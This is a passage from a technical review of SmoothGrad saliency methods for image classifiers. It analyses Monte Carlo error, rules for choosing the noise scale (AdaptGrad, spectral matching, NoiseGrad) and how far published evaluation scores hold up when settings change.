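They found the same upward trend for both pairs of networks and on all three similarity measures. They think this can mislead users, because two very different classifiers appear to have similar explanations. Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative signals on the way back through the network, had a similar effect, raising the average similarity between the two ResNets' maps from 0.239 to 0.377.

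But removing random error would produce the same trend even if nothing misleading were going on. If B is any fixed map, the expected cosine similarity between B and an n-sample SmoothGrad map is approximately

$$\cos(\hat{M}_n, B) \approx \cos(M_\infty, B)\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+k}}$$

where M∞ is the map with unlimited samples. A noisy map resembles everything less than its noise-free version does, so more samples bring it closer to any map that the noise-free version resembles. SSIM is not a cosine, but the values in the example also rise quickly at first and then level off.

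The two explanations apply to different parts of the rise. Going from 0 to 50 samples also raises σ from 0 to 0.15, which changes the function the map explains. This step accounts for 0.149 of the total increase of 0.220. From 50 samples on, σ is constant, and the remaining 0.071 comes only from averaging away random error.

The warning is therefore reasonable for σ but not for n. The regular network's gradient does fluctuate more than the robust network's, and smoothing hides that difference. A user who wants to see it can lower σ or look at the vanilla gradients. A small n would also make the two networks' maps look different, but only because it would leave random specks in one of them.

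SSIM may also rise because both maps are smooth. Comparing the regular model's map with the robust model's gradient for an unrelated image would test this. If SSIM rose just as much there, the trend would not be evidence that the two networks' explanations had converged.

### Why stronger noise needs more samples

The same study's supplementary materials also compare maps at σ = 0.1 and 0.3 with a reference at 0.2. The regular models' maps again changed more than the robust models' maps. The average rank correlation was 2.5 times higher for the robust GoogLeNet than for the regular one. For the image with the largest gap between the ResNets, the SSIM was 0.23 for the regular network and 0.85 for the robust one. As σ rose, the regular ResNet's maps of that image became noisier, while the robust ResNet's became smoother.

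A larger σ smooths more, but at a fixed n it can also make the map noisier. Wider noise usually makes the derivatives vary more between copies, and it also shrinks their average because more of them cancel. Random error therefore makes up a larger share of the map, and rescaling the map for display brightens the error along with the remaining signal.

The slow sine wave from earlier, which completes one cycle between black (0) and white (1), shows how fast this can happen. The table gives the mean and spread of the wave's derivative at its steepest point, as percentages of the noise-free value.

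| σ | Mean | Spread | Error relative to the mean at n = 50 | Samples for an error of one third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 82 percent | 23 percent | 4 percent | 1 |
| 0.2 | 45 percent | 56 percent | 17 percent | 14 |
| 0.3 | 17 percent | 69 percent | 57 percent | 149 |

Raising the noise from 20 to 30 percent increases the required sample count more than tenfold. The gradient's spread grows by less than a quarter, so most of the increase comes from its shrinking mean. If the noise is small enough that all the copies stay in one linear region, a single sample is enough. A robust model's gradient varies less over the same noise, so its maps can keep getting smoother.

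The σ experiment used the default sample count, so the map at each noise scale contained its own random error. Two maps at the same σ but with different seeds would also have differed, and the study doesn't report by how much. Some of the apparent sensitivity to σ is therefore probably Monte Carlo error. A fairer comparison would raise n at each noise scale until the half-averages agreed equally well.

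It is also unclear what unit Bansal and colleagues used for σ. They call it a standard deviation, but they followed the original SmoothGrad code, which sets the noise as a fraction of the input range, 0.15 by default. If they instead used 0.15 as an absolute value on ImageNet-normalised inputs, the noise was only about 3 percent of the range.

### What a visual plateau can show

The 2017 recommendation is based on maps made with 10 percent noise. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed AdaptGrad, a variant that sets σ separately for each pixel, saw SmoothGrad maps settle at around 50 to 70 samples. They judged this from one photograph of a dog, using the VGG16 network at 20 percent noise. The two observations are close, but neither study measured how far the settled map was from the one that unlimited samples would produce.

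A map can stop changing visibly long before it is accurate. If a program adds samples to the same running average, the 100-sample map includes all the samples in the 50-sample map. With k = 50, those two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so they look much alike. But the 50-sample map's similarity to the limit is only 0.71, and its similarity to an independent 100-sample map would be 0.58. Comparing maps at increasing n is therefore a weak test of convergence unless each map uses fresh noise.

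At 100 samples, Zhou and colleagues still saw specks around the dog's outline and had trouble making out details of its face. They attribute this to out-of-range pixel values, but leftover Monte Carlo error would look the same. Comparing two maps made from independent noise samples would distinguish the two causes, because specks that would remain with unlimited samples appear in the same places in both maps, while specks from Monte Carlo error move.

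### Getting more out of each sample

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) recommends comparing any variance-reduction technique with simply drawing more samples, which halves the variance for twice the computation. Several standard techniques look unpromising for SmoothGrad by that comparison.

One of them, antithetic sampling, uses each noise pattern twice, once as drawn and once with its sign reversed. This helps if the two gradients err in opposite directions. For the sine wave above, the two gradients are identical, so half the computation is wasted. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024), which deals with smoothed functions in general, found that antithetic sampling mostly did worse than other ways of reducing variance. It also considers spreading the samples evenly over a grid. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a grid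 with two points per dimension would need 2 to the power of 150,528 samples.

The formula of Zhou, Ma and colleagues also lets the program draw noise from a different distribution and correct for the difference with weights. In so many dimensions, however, the weights quickly become useless. If the sampling distribution is a Gaussian only 1 percent wider than the intended one, the average squared weight is in the trillions, so a few samples would dominate the result.

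Gan and colleagues' Median Test for Feature Attribution (MeTFA) computes a map for each of n noisy copies, takes the median of each pixel's values, and reports how certain that median is. If the values come from a continuous distribution, each has a 50 percent chance of exceeding the true median, so the number that do has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. This gives a valid confidence interval for the median even when n is small, without assuming that the values are normally distributed.

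MeTFA can mark the pixels whose median is significantly above or below a threshold. At the 5 percent level this takes at least five samples, and the paper uses ten because five leave too many pixels undecided. The 5 percent level applies to each pixel separately, so in a map of 50,176 pixels about 2,500 could be marked by chance.

It can also produce a smoothed map by averaging only the values inside each pixel's confidence interval. With ten samples, this drops the lowest value and the two highest. On ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, the resulting maps varied 6 percent less between runs than SmoothGrad's at 10 samples, 4 percent less at 50 and 3 percent less at 70. SmoothGrad could match the 50-sample result with about five extra samples. When the input image was noisy too, the advantage at 50 samples grew to about 10 percent.

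Even this small gain may partly reflect a difference in scale. MeTFA requires scores between 0 and 1, and the median of such scores is often lower than the mean because a few pixels in a few copies have very large values. Lower scores make the map darker, so it varies less in absolute terms without being more reliable.

The median also estimates a different quantity from SmoothGrad's mean. If a ReLU switches a pixel's derivative to 1 in 69 percent of the noisy copies and to 0 in the rest, SmoothGrad converges to 0.69 and MeTFA to 1. In general, a map of medians is not the gradient of the blurred score, however many samples it uses. MeTFA's significance test is useful for finding pixels that are consistently important under noise, but for estimating the SmoothGrad map, the two half-averages are simpler and measure the error in the mean.

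## Choosing the noise for each image or each pixel

The SmoothGrad paper acknowledges that the ideal noise level depends on the image but offers no way to find it. Four later methods try to set the noise from data. Goh and colleagues search for the σ that gives each image the best score, and Zhou and colleagues calculate a separate σ for each pixel from its brightness. Mehrpanah and colleagues pick each image's σ from the size of its gradients at several noise scales. Bykov and colleagues add noise to the network's weights and set its strength according to how much accuracy the network loses.

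| Method | Sets the noise for | Decides from | Cost compared with a fixed σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothTaylor with adaptive noising | each image | a score of the finished map | up to 41 maps instead of one, plus scoring |
| AdaptGrad | each pixel | distance from black or white | the same |
| Spectral matching | each image | total squared gradient | one map for every σ tried |
| NoiseGrad | each network | accuracy on labelled images | same number of gradients, but slower |

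Applied work still tends to fix the noise in advance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) and Beylier and colleagues (2025) both did this, and Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists σ as a setting for the user to supply.

### Searching for the best score on each image

Goh and colleagues built their search for SmoothTaylor, the variant that multiplies each noisy gradient by its noise. The search can minimise either of the two measures from their fixed-σ experiments: the perturbation score, which tracks the class score as the program destroys the top-ranked regions, or total variation. It runs as follows:

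1. Start with σ equal to the average absolute value of the image's normalised pixels.
2. Make a map from 150 noisy copies and compute its score.
3. Try a σ that is 0.1 higher. If the score gets worse, try one that is 0.1 lower.
4. If neither helps, shrink the step by 10 percent.
5. Stop after 20 rounds, or earlier if too many rounds fail (the paper sets this limit at 3), and keep the σ with the best score.

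The starting σ depends on how far the image is from the dataset's average colour. It is about 2.4, or 51 percent of the range, for a completely white image and zero for a uniform image in the average colour. These values have little to do with how quickly the network's gradient changes around the image. The search can move σ by up to 2 in 20 rounds, so it can recover from a bad start, but it may also settle in a local minimum. The search is also fairly coarse, because the limit on failed rounds keeps the step from shrinking much below 0.07, about 1.5 percent of the range.

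The table compares the tuned maps with two fixed noise scales. Lower is better in every column.

| Choice of σ | Samples | Perturbation, DenseNet121 | Perturbation, ResNet152 | Total variation, DenseNet121 | Total variation, ResNet152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 200 | 21.13 | 20.78 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Fixed at 0.7 | 200 | 21.30 | 21.14 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Tuned for perturbation | 150 | 19.55 | 19.30 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
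| Tuned for smoothness | 150 | 22.14 | 22.52 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The best fixed σ scored 21.13 on DenseNet121 and 20.78 on ResNet152, and tuning lowered each perturbation score by about 1.5 points. That is a large gain, since the best fixed σ scored only a little over 2 points better than almost no noise. On DenseNet121, changing σ from 0.3 to 0.7 for all images hardly affects the average score. If the gain is real, the best σ must therefore differ a lot from image to image, and these differences cancel in the average. Goh and colleagues report only the scores, not the σ values the search chose, so this can't be checked directly.

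Some of the gain may be luck, because the search selects σ by the same score the paper then reports. The score is random, since it depends on the noise in the map and on the random values that replace each region. If one image's score typically varied by 1 point between runs at the same σ, the best of ten runs would be about 1.5 points below the average, even if σ made no difference. The paper doesn't report how much the score varies between runs. Choosing σ with one set of random numbers and scoring the map with another would remove this bias.

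Even with fresh random numbers, the perturbation score would still be used for both tuning and testing. A program could get an even lower score without computing a gradient, by trying many orders of regions and keeping the most destructive one. Checking whether the explanation improved after tuning on this score requires a different measure, such as infidelity.

Each search is better judged by the measure it did not optimise. Maps tuned for perturbation had about the same total variation as maps with σ fixed at 0.7 and the same 150 samples (1.15 and 1.04), so the better perturbation score did not come with more speckle. Tuning for low total variation made the perturbation score worse than at any fixed σ between 0.3 and 1. Total variation takes much less computation than the perturbation score, but minimising it evidently selects too much noise for many images.

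Tuning for perturbation takes much more computation than using a fixed σ. Each σ requires 150 forward and backward passes for the map, then 1,500 forward passes for the score, because the program destroys 30 regions and tries 50 random fills for each. The search evaluates the starting value and up to two more in each of 20 rounds, so it can make 41 evaluations. One image can therefore require 67,650 forward and 6,150 backward passes, compared with 150 of each for a fixed σ. If a forward and backward pass together take 10 milliseconds and the forward pass is a third of that, the search takes up to four and a half minutes, while a fixed σ takes 1.5 seconds. Tuning for total variation takes about one minute at most because it needs no scoring passes.

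### A separate noise scale for every pixel

AdaptGrad, from Zhou and colleagues, is designed to reduce the share of noisy pixel values that fall outside the valid range. In their test at 20 percent noise, that share was 12.62 percent. Every photograph had some out-of-range values, as expected with about 150,000 values per noisy copy.

The share of noisy values that fall outside the pixel range is roughly proportional to the noise level α. If the original pixel values are spread evenly over the range, the share is about 0.8α, which is 16 percent at a noise level of 20 percent and 8 percent at 10 percent. Photographs probably have a slightly smaller share because they contain more mid-tones.

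AdaptGrad limits this share by giving pixels near black or white less noise. For pixel i, let d_i be the distance to the nearer end of the legal range. The noise scale is

$$\sigma_i = \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erfinv}\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)}, \qquad d_i = \min\left(x_i - x_{\min},\; x_{\max} - x_i\right)$$

where erfinv is the inverse of the error function and c is a confidence level, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.95. The denominator is then 2.24. The program draws each pixel's noise with its own σ_i and averages the gradients as usual, so the method takes no more passes than SmoothGrad.

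The next table compares the formula's result for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 with SmoothGrad at 20 percent noise.

| Pixel value | AdaptGrad σ | Outside the range | SmoothGrad σ | Outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 2.5 percent | 0.2 | 1.2 percent |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.134 | 1.3 percent | 0.2 | 6.7 percent |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.045 | 1.3 percent | 0.2 | 31 percent |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | none | 0.2 | 50 percent |

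A confidence level of 0.95 suggests that up to 5 percent of the values may fall outside the range, but the printed formula allows at most 2.5 percent. The formula converts c to (1 + c)/2, which is unnecessary because the inverse error function already accounts for a symmetric interval. With erfinv(c), the denominator would be 1.96 and every σ would be 14 percent larger. The paper calculates that, for evenly spread pixels, an average of 1.4 percent of the values fall outside the range, which agrees with the printed formula.

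The confidence level c has a weak effect on σ. Raising c from 0.95 to 0.999 lowers the σ of a mid-grey pixel from 0.22 to 0.14. Zhou and colleagues admit that they still choose c empirically, so AdaptGrad replaces one setting with another, although the new one has a narrower range of sensible values.

On ImageNet-normalised inputs, the limits should also differ by channel. The paper's example uses −2.12 and 2.64 for all values, but the red channel's maximum is 2.25. With these limits, a red value at its maximum would get a σ of 0.17, and half of its noisy copies would still exceed that maximum.

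### What AdaptGrad does to dark, bright and mid-grey pixels

Because σ depends on brightness, AdaptGrad smooths a night scene much less than a photograph taken in fog. An image whose pixels are all completely black or white gets no noise, so the result is the vanilla gradient. Images of handwritten digits come close to this case, since most of their pixels are pure background or the middle of a stroke.

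Zhou and colleagues used a small MNIST network to test whether AdaptGrad depends on what the network has learned (consistency) and is unaffected by shifting the dataset by a constant (invariance). AdaptGrad scored 0.0203 for consistency and 0.3480 for invariance, compared with 0.0209 and 0.3483 for the vanilla gradient and 0.0189 and 0.3625 for SmoothGrad. The paper concludes that AdaptGrad passes both checks. But AdaptGrad adds very little noise on MNIST, which explains why its scores are so close to the vanilla gradient's and means the checks hardly test it.

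Uneven noise can also distort the comparison between pixels. Suppose the class score responds to two pixels in the same way, with one slow wave between black and white, and both pixels are where the slope is steepest. SmoothGrad reduces both derivatives by the same factor. AdaptGrad keeps 37 percent of the derivative for a mid-grey pixel but 96 percent for a pixel with value 0.1, so the darker pixel looks 2.6 times as important. As with the earlier single-pixel examples, the difference is smaller when the network combines many pixels. Still, part of an AdaptGrad map may reflect the photograph's brightness instead of what the network uses.

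Sarpong and Commey's result that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model requires the noise to stay the same when the image changes. With AdaptGrad, brightening a pixel also changes its σ, and the map leaves out that effect. The map is therefore the gradient of a blurred score only if all the noise scales are held fixed at their values for this image. Any method that sets σ separately for each image has the same limitation, so a difference between two images' maps may come from a difference in blur.

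### Whether less noise would do as well

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet mainly by sparseness, measured with the Gini index. The index is 0 if all pixels have the same saliency and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the saliency.

| Network | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad, 20 percent | AdaptGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 0.5421 | 0.5334 | 0.5608 |
| Inception v3 | 0.5546 | 0.5422 | 0.5621 |
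| ResNet-50 | 0.5626 | 0.5536 | 0.5659 |

They also combined both kinds of smoothing with gradient times input, two versions of Integrated Gradients and NoiseGrad. AdaptGrad gave a sparser map than SmoothGrad in all 15 comparisons, but the differences for plain gradients are small. A sparse map can also be wrong, since a map with one bright pixel in a random place would score almost 1 for sparseness.

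AdaptGrad also uses less noise than the SmoothGrad setting it is compared with. For evenly spread pixels, its average σ is 11 percent of the range, compared with SmoothGrad's 20 percent. Zhou and colleagues describe 20 percent as the recommended setting, but it is the top of the original range of settings, which also includes 11 percent. Their tables do not include SmoothGrad at a lower noise level, so it is unclear whether the advantage comes from adapting the noise to each pixel or from using less of it.

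There is some reason to suspect the second. Wider noise leaves more Monte Carlo error at the same sample count, and this error spreads saliency over the whole map. The absolute values of a single-channel map made only of random error, equally strong everywhere, would have a Gini index of 0.41. Adding such error to a map with an index of 0.54 would therefore make it less sparse. Zhou and colleagues also found that AdaptGrad's maps looked clearly cleaner with as few as 10 samples, as expected from a method that uses less noise.

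Two more runs would largely settle whether AdaptGrad's maps benefit from less noise or from the absence of illegal values. SmoothGrad at 11 percent noise would have about the same average σ as AdaptGrad but would still push roughly 9 percent of values outside the legal range if pixel values were evenly spread. SmoothGrad at 20 percent noise with every value clipped to the legal range would remove the illegal values without reducing the noise on mid-grey pixels. If the 11 percent maps are as good as AdaptGrad's, less noise is enough. If only the clipped maps are as good, illegal values were the problem. Clipping also makes black pixels brighter on average (by 0.08 at a σ of 0.2), whereas AdaptGrad keeps each pixel's average brightness unchanged.

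Zhou and colleagues recognise another weakness in AdaptGrad. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the nearer limit of a pixel's range alone determines σ. A dark pixel therefore gets little noise in either direction, even though it could become much brighter without leaving the range, and more of the original gradient's fluctuations may remain.

### Matching the noise to the network's frequencies

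Mehrpanah and colleagues choose σ for SmoothGrad-Squared. Their frequency analysis treats each noise scale as a filter that favours a certain band of the network's response, and they look for the filter that best matches the network's own spectrum. Nobody can measure that spectrum directly for a large network. According to their theory, however, the average squared gradient already contains the overlap between the two, so dividing it by the size of the filter gives the cosine similarity. For Gaussian noise, this amounts to maximising

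$$J(\sigma) = \sigma^{5/2}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[M_{c,i}^2\right]$$

where the sum runs over all pixels and the expectation is the usual average over noisy inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Increase the noise until the entropy of the network's predictions stops rising, and take the last level before that as the maximum. The paper calls this level σ = 1.
2. For each σ on a grid from 0 to 1, mix the image with noise in the proportions 1 − σ and σ, and compute the SmoothGrad-Squared map.
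3. Add up all the values in the map and multiply the total by σ to the power of 5/2.
4. Use the map from the σ with the highest result.

A σ of 0.5 therefore means half of the maximum noise, not 50 percent of the pixel range. The method also explains the log of the class probability instead of the logit.

The factor σ^(5/2) strongly favours wide noise. Doubling σ multiplies it by 5.7, so the smaller σ is chosen only if the total squared gradient falls by more than that factor. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so J keeps rising with σ and the largest available σ is chosen, even though noise has no effect on the map. The sine wave from the frequency section behaves much the same way, because its exact squared average levels off under wide noise instead of falling to zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues expect a peak because their formula for squared gradients, which contains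 the faulty step, suppresses fast waves.

They found peaks in J for a ResNet-50 on both ImageNet and Food101, but the mixing step could create a peak by itself. If the program differentiates with respect to the original image, each derivative includes a factor of 1 − σ. For a linear classifier, J is then proportional to σ^(5/2)(1 − σ)², which peaks at σ = 0.56 whatever the weights are. The paper's notation suggests that the derivative is instead taken with respect to the noisy image, in which case this factor does not appear. Running the procedure on a linear model would be an easy check, and it is worth doing because the σ selected for the example photographs, 0.5, is close to 0.56.

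The paper calls the selected σ optimal only in the sense that it extracts the most information under this formula, whether or not a person would find that information relevant. The rule also makes explanations more consistent, as the paper argues, because users no longer choose σ themselves, but the same would be true if everyone used 10 percent.

### SpectralLens and its scores

SpectralLens avoids selecting a single σ. It averages squared gradients over noise scales drawn evenly between 0 and the maximum:

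$$\text{SL}^2(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[M_c(\tilde{x}_{\sigma,\varepsilon})^2\right]\right]$$

where x̃ is the image mixed with noise at scale σ. A program can draw a new σ for each noisy copy, so it doesn't need a full set of samples at every noise scale. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept sampling until the estimate changed by less than 0.005, which took 256 samples per image on average. If each σ on a grid of ten needed that many, spectral matching would take about 2,560.

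SpectralLens still requires the user to choose the maximum noise and how often each σ occurs. The paper uses an even spread for simplicity. The method averages the maps without rescaling them, so noise levels that produce larger gradients have more influence on the result.

A companion map called ArgLens shows the σ at which each pixel's squared average is highest. Mehrpanah and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the pixel's influence comes from rapid, fragile variation. In one example photograph, the animal's nose appeared as a slower, more stable feature than the rest of its head. But ArgLens may instead show where a pixel starts on the curve. In the sine wave example, the squared average is highest without noise if the pixel starts on a steep part of the wave, and under wide noise if it starts on a flat part, regardless of how fast the wave is.

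The paper tests these choices with deletion and insertion scores on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad, 10 percent noise | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, 10 percent noise | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ matched to each image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
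| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

Matching σ to each image helped on the transformer, where it also raised the insertion score from 0.375 to 0.412. On the ResNet, its deletion score was 0.030 worse than that of the 10 percent rule, about four times the margin of error the paper gives for each score. SpectralLens had a better deletion score than the matched σ on both networks, but a worse one than fixed noise on the ResNet. Mehrpanah and colleagues emphasise Food101, where they report that matching improved on the fixed rule by adapting to a different kind of image.

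Even the gains may not come from the choice of σ alone. The fixed-noise maps add noise to the image, while the matched maps and SpectralLens mix the two, which fades the image as the noise increases. This difference is less worrying because Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the network responded mainly to the ratio of image to noise, not to how they were combined. Repeating the 10 percent setting with mixed noise would remove the doubt.

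The smoother activation functions that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested in 2025 reduce the need for smoothing, but they don't help explain an existing ReLU network.

### Setting weight noise by lost accuracy

The random factors by which NoiseGrad multiplies the weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ_NG. Bykov and colleagues could not carry over the 10 to 20 percent rule, because weights have no fixed range, so they tied the noise to the network's performance. They define the relative accuracy drop as

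$$\text{AD}(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{\text{ACC}(\sigma) - \text{ACC}(\infty)}{\text{ACC}(0) - \text{ACC}(\infty)}$$

where ACC(0) is the normal accuracy and ACC(∞) is the accuracy of guessing. The user increases σ_NG until the drop reaches about 5 percent. For a network that classifies ten kinds of digit with 98.5 percent accuracy, chance is 10 percent, so the target is 94.1 percent.

This gives one noise scale per network, which applies to every image. It requires labelled test images, and the paper recommends accuracy as the measure only if the classes are balanced. Tuning takes a few runs over a test set, but the user has to do it only once.

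The rule's 5 percent accuracy drop is roughly where localisation peaked on the digit images, and Bykov and colleagues then used the same kind of data for their main comparison. That comparison therefore favoured the rule, and the ImageNet results are a more independent test. On ImageNet, they used a σ_NG of 0.2 and did not report the accuracy drop it caused.

FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the weights. The paper gives two different rules for it:

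- The main text halves both noise scales, the one from the SmoothGrad rule and the one from the 5 percent rule.
- The appendix fixes the image noise at 10 percent and then raises the weight noise until the two together cause a 5 percent drop in accuracy.

No amount of weight noise can satisfy the second rule if 10 percent image noise alone lowers the network's accuracy by more than 5 percent. This may well happen, since Bykov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 percent lowers accuracy significantly. The ImageNet experiments used the halving rule, with a σ_NG of 0.1 and image noise with a standard deviation of 0.24, or 5 percent of the range.

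The table shows the results for 256 digit images with a ResNet-9 and 250 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18. SmoothGrad used 20 percent noise on the digits and 10 percent on ImageNet. Localisation is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall on the object. Faithfulness is the correlation between the saliency of 32 randomly chosen pixels and the drop in the class score from turning them black. Lower sensitivity is better.

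| Method | Localisation, digits | Localisation, ImageNet | Faithfulness, digits | Faithfulness, ImageNet | Sensitivity, digits | Sensitivity, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.732 | 0.548 | 0.341 | 0.021 | 0.076 | 0.028 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.688 | 0.347 | 0.033 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.685 | 0.364 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.747 | 0.370 | 0.041 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

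On ImageNet, NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad are practically tied, so moving the noise to the weights helps little on its own. FusionGrad has the best value in every column, with a clear gain in ImageNet localisation. The faithfulness correlations on ImageNet are close to zero for all four methods, probably because blackening 32 scattered pixels out of 50,176 hardly affects the score.

Bykov and colleagues also applied the methods to Integrated Gradients. Their faithfulness values for it on ImageNet match those for the digits to four decimal places, including the standard deviations, so one set is almost certainly a copying error.

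FusionGrad's advantage may come partly from its sample count. The paper recommends 10 noisy images for each of 10 noisy networks, or 100 gradient maps in total, but doesn't state how many samples SmoothGrad used in these tables. Halving the image noise should also reduce the Monte Carlo error. SmoothGrad with 5 percent noise and 100 samples would be a useful control. The paper does include a grid of noise levels, but only for localisation on the digits.

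With 100 samples on a GPU, NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad to compute gradient maps from a ResNet-18, and about twice as long for Integrated Gradients. The extra time is spent drawing random factors for roughly 11.7 million weights, whereas SmoothGrad needs only about 150,000 random numbers per copy of the image. FusionGrad can use each noisy network for ten images, so it should need far fewer weight draws for the same number of gradients.

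The accuracy rule could also set the noise for ordinary SmoothGrad. A user would add noise to a labelled test set, find the σ at which accuracy falls by 5 percent, and use it for that network. A robust model would probably get more noise than a fragile one, whereas a fixed percentage does not adjust for robustness. Since noise of 10 to 20 percent significantly reduces accuracy, the rule would often give a lower σ than is usually recommended. Bykov and colleagues did not test this, and the best accuracy drop for image noise may differ from the 5 percent they found for weight noise.

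## Whether evaluation results survive a change of settings

Studies that compare explanation methods usually run SmoothGrad at one noise scale σ and one sample count n. Readers may conclude from the results that one image's map is good, that SmoothGrad scores well on average, or that it beats another method. Changing n can change a single image's score by a fifth or more, but much of that variation probably cancels out in a dataset average. The effect of σ is harder to remove by averaging, because some tests by design give higher scores to maps made with a particular σ.

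### Scores for single images

Bansal and colleagues also scored their maps made with 50 to 800 samples, with σ fixed at 0.15. They used the insertion and deletion scores and a localisation error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object. For each image, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of each metric across the sample counts, then averaged both over all 1,735 images. The number after ± in the table is therefore the typical spread of one image's score as the sample count changes.

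| Network | Localisation error | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 0.274 ± 0.138 | 0.163 ± 0.039 | 0.209 ± 0.045 |
| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.280 ± 0.054 | 0.215 ± 0.009 | 0.243 ± 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 ± 0.114 | 0.201 ± 0.039 | 0.234 ± 0.045 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.257 ± 0.061 | 0.275 ± 0.009 | 0.305 ± 0.010 |

For the regular ResNet-50, the spread is 43 percent of the mean for localisation and 19 percent for insertion and deletion. For the robust version, it is 24 percent for localisation and about 3 percent for insertion and deletion.

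Localisation may vary most because the usual test applies a threshold, so a map either finds the object or misses it. If Bansal and colleagues scored it that way, a spread of 0.114 over five sample counts means the result changed at least once for roughly a quarter of the images.

Some of this spread would have appeared even with n fixed, because a new random seed also changes the map. The study doesn't separate the effect of the seed from the effect of n. Either way, a deletion score for one photograph from one SmoothGrad run is weak evidence about that map unless the network is robust.

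### What the dataset average hides

If the images' scores vary independently, the average over 1,735 images varies about 42 times less than a single score. The spread then shrinks from 0.114 to 0.003 for localisation and from 0.045 to 0.001 for deletion. A paper could therefore report an average that is correct to two decimal places even though many of the individual scores are unreliable.

If a setting shifts every image's score in the same direction, the shifts don't cancel out in the dataset average. Bansal and colleagues measured how much dataset averages changed for three other methods, but not for SmoothGrad. One of the three was LIME, which hides random groups of image regions and fits a linear model to the resulting class scores. Changing the number of regions moved LIME's average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing its random seed.

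SmoothGrad's random seed should behave like LIME's. The noise scale probably behaves more like LIME's number of regions, since it changes which function every map explains. The sample count may have some of both effects, because extra samples reduce random error in all the maps. Bansal and colleagues varied the noise scale only to compare the maps with one another, and their supplementary materials give no accuracy scores for that experiment.

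The published averages still show which rankings are likely to hold if the sample count n changes. The next table adds LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest area that must be blurred to suppress the class score. All scores are for the regular ResNet-50.

| Method | Setting varied | Localisation error | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | sample count | 0.263 ± 0.114 | 0.201 ± 0.039 | 0.234 ± 0.045 |
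| Meaningful Perturbation | random seed | 0.265 ± 0.189 | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.206 ± 0.052 |
| LIME | random seed | 0.295 ± 0.157 | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.180 ± 0.028 |

SmoothGrad's insertion score is so far behind Meaningful Perturbation's that no plausible choice of n would close the gap. Insertion here starts from a blank image, so a method that restores whole regions may have an advantage over one that restores scattered pixels. In localisation, SmoothGrad leads by 0.002, which is too small a difference to rank the two methods. In deletion it trails by 0.028, a clear difference between averages but smaller than the spread within one image, so on many photographs the order could depend on n. These results don't show how the methods would compare at another σ.

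### Removing pixels and retraining

The best-known negative result about SmoothGrad comes from ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), the benchmark of Hooker and colleagues. It avoids testing a network on images unlike its training data:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, from 10 to 90 percent of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the modified images, five times.
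4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. A low accuracy means that the map found the informative pixels.

They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. The table shows the results of both tests on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and on Food 101. The networks' accuracy on unmodified images was 66.65 percent for Birdsnap and 84.54 percent for Food 101.

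| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food 101, top 90% removed | Food 101, top 10% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Vanilla gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

When the top pixels are removed, SmoothGrad does much worse than a random ranking, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do far better. When the top pixels are kept, SmoothGrad scores best of the five methods. Hooker and colleagues set the second test aside because it separated the methods poorly, although the Birdsnap accuracies range from 37 to 65 percent when 10 percent of the pixels are kept.

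The sign of the gradient probably explains the odd pattern. The benchmark ranks SmoothGrad's pixels by their signed values, so pixels with strongly negative derivatives come last. Removing the top 90 percent leaves those pixels, and a network trained on them reaches 65.02 percent accuracy on Birdsnap, compared with 64.64 percent for a network trained on the most positive 10 percent. Both ends of the ranking evidently contain a lot of information, so SmoothGrad may have found the important pixels, which the signed ranking then split between top and bottom.

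*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network extra clues. If SmoothGrad's extreme values cluster on the bird, those positions could reveal its outline.

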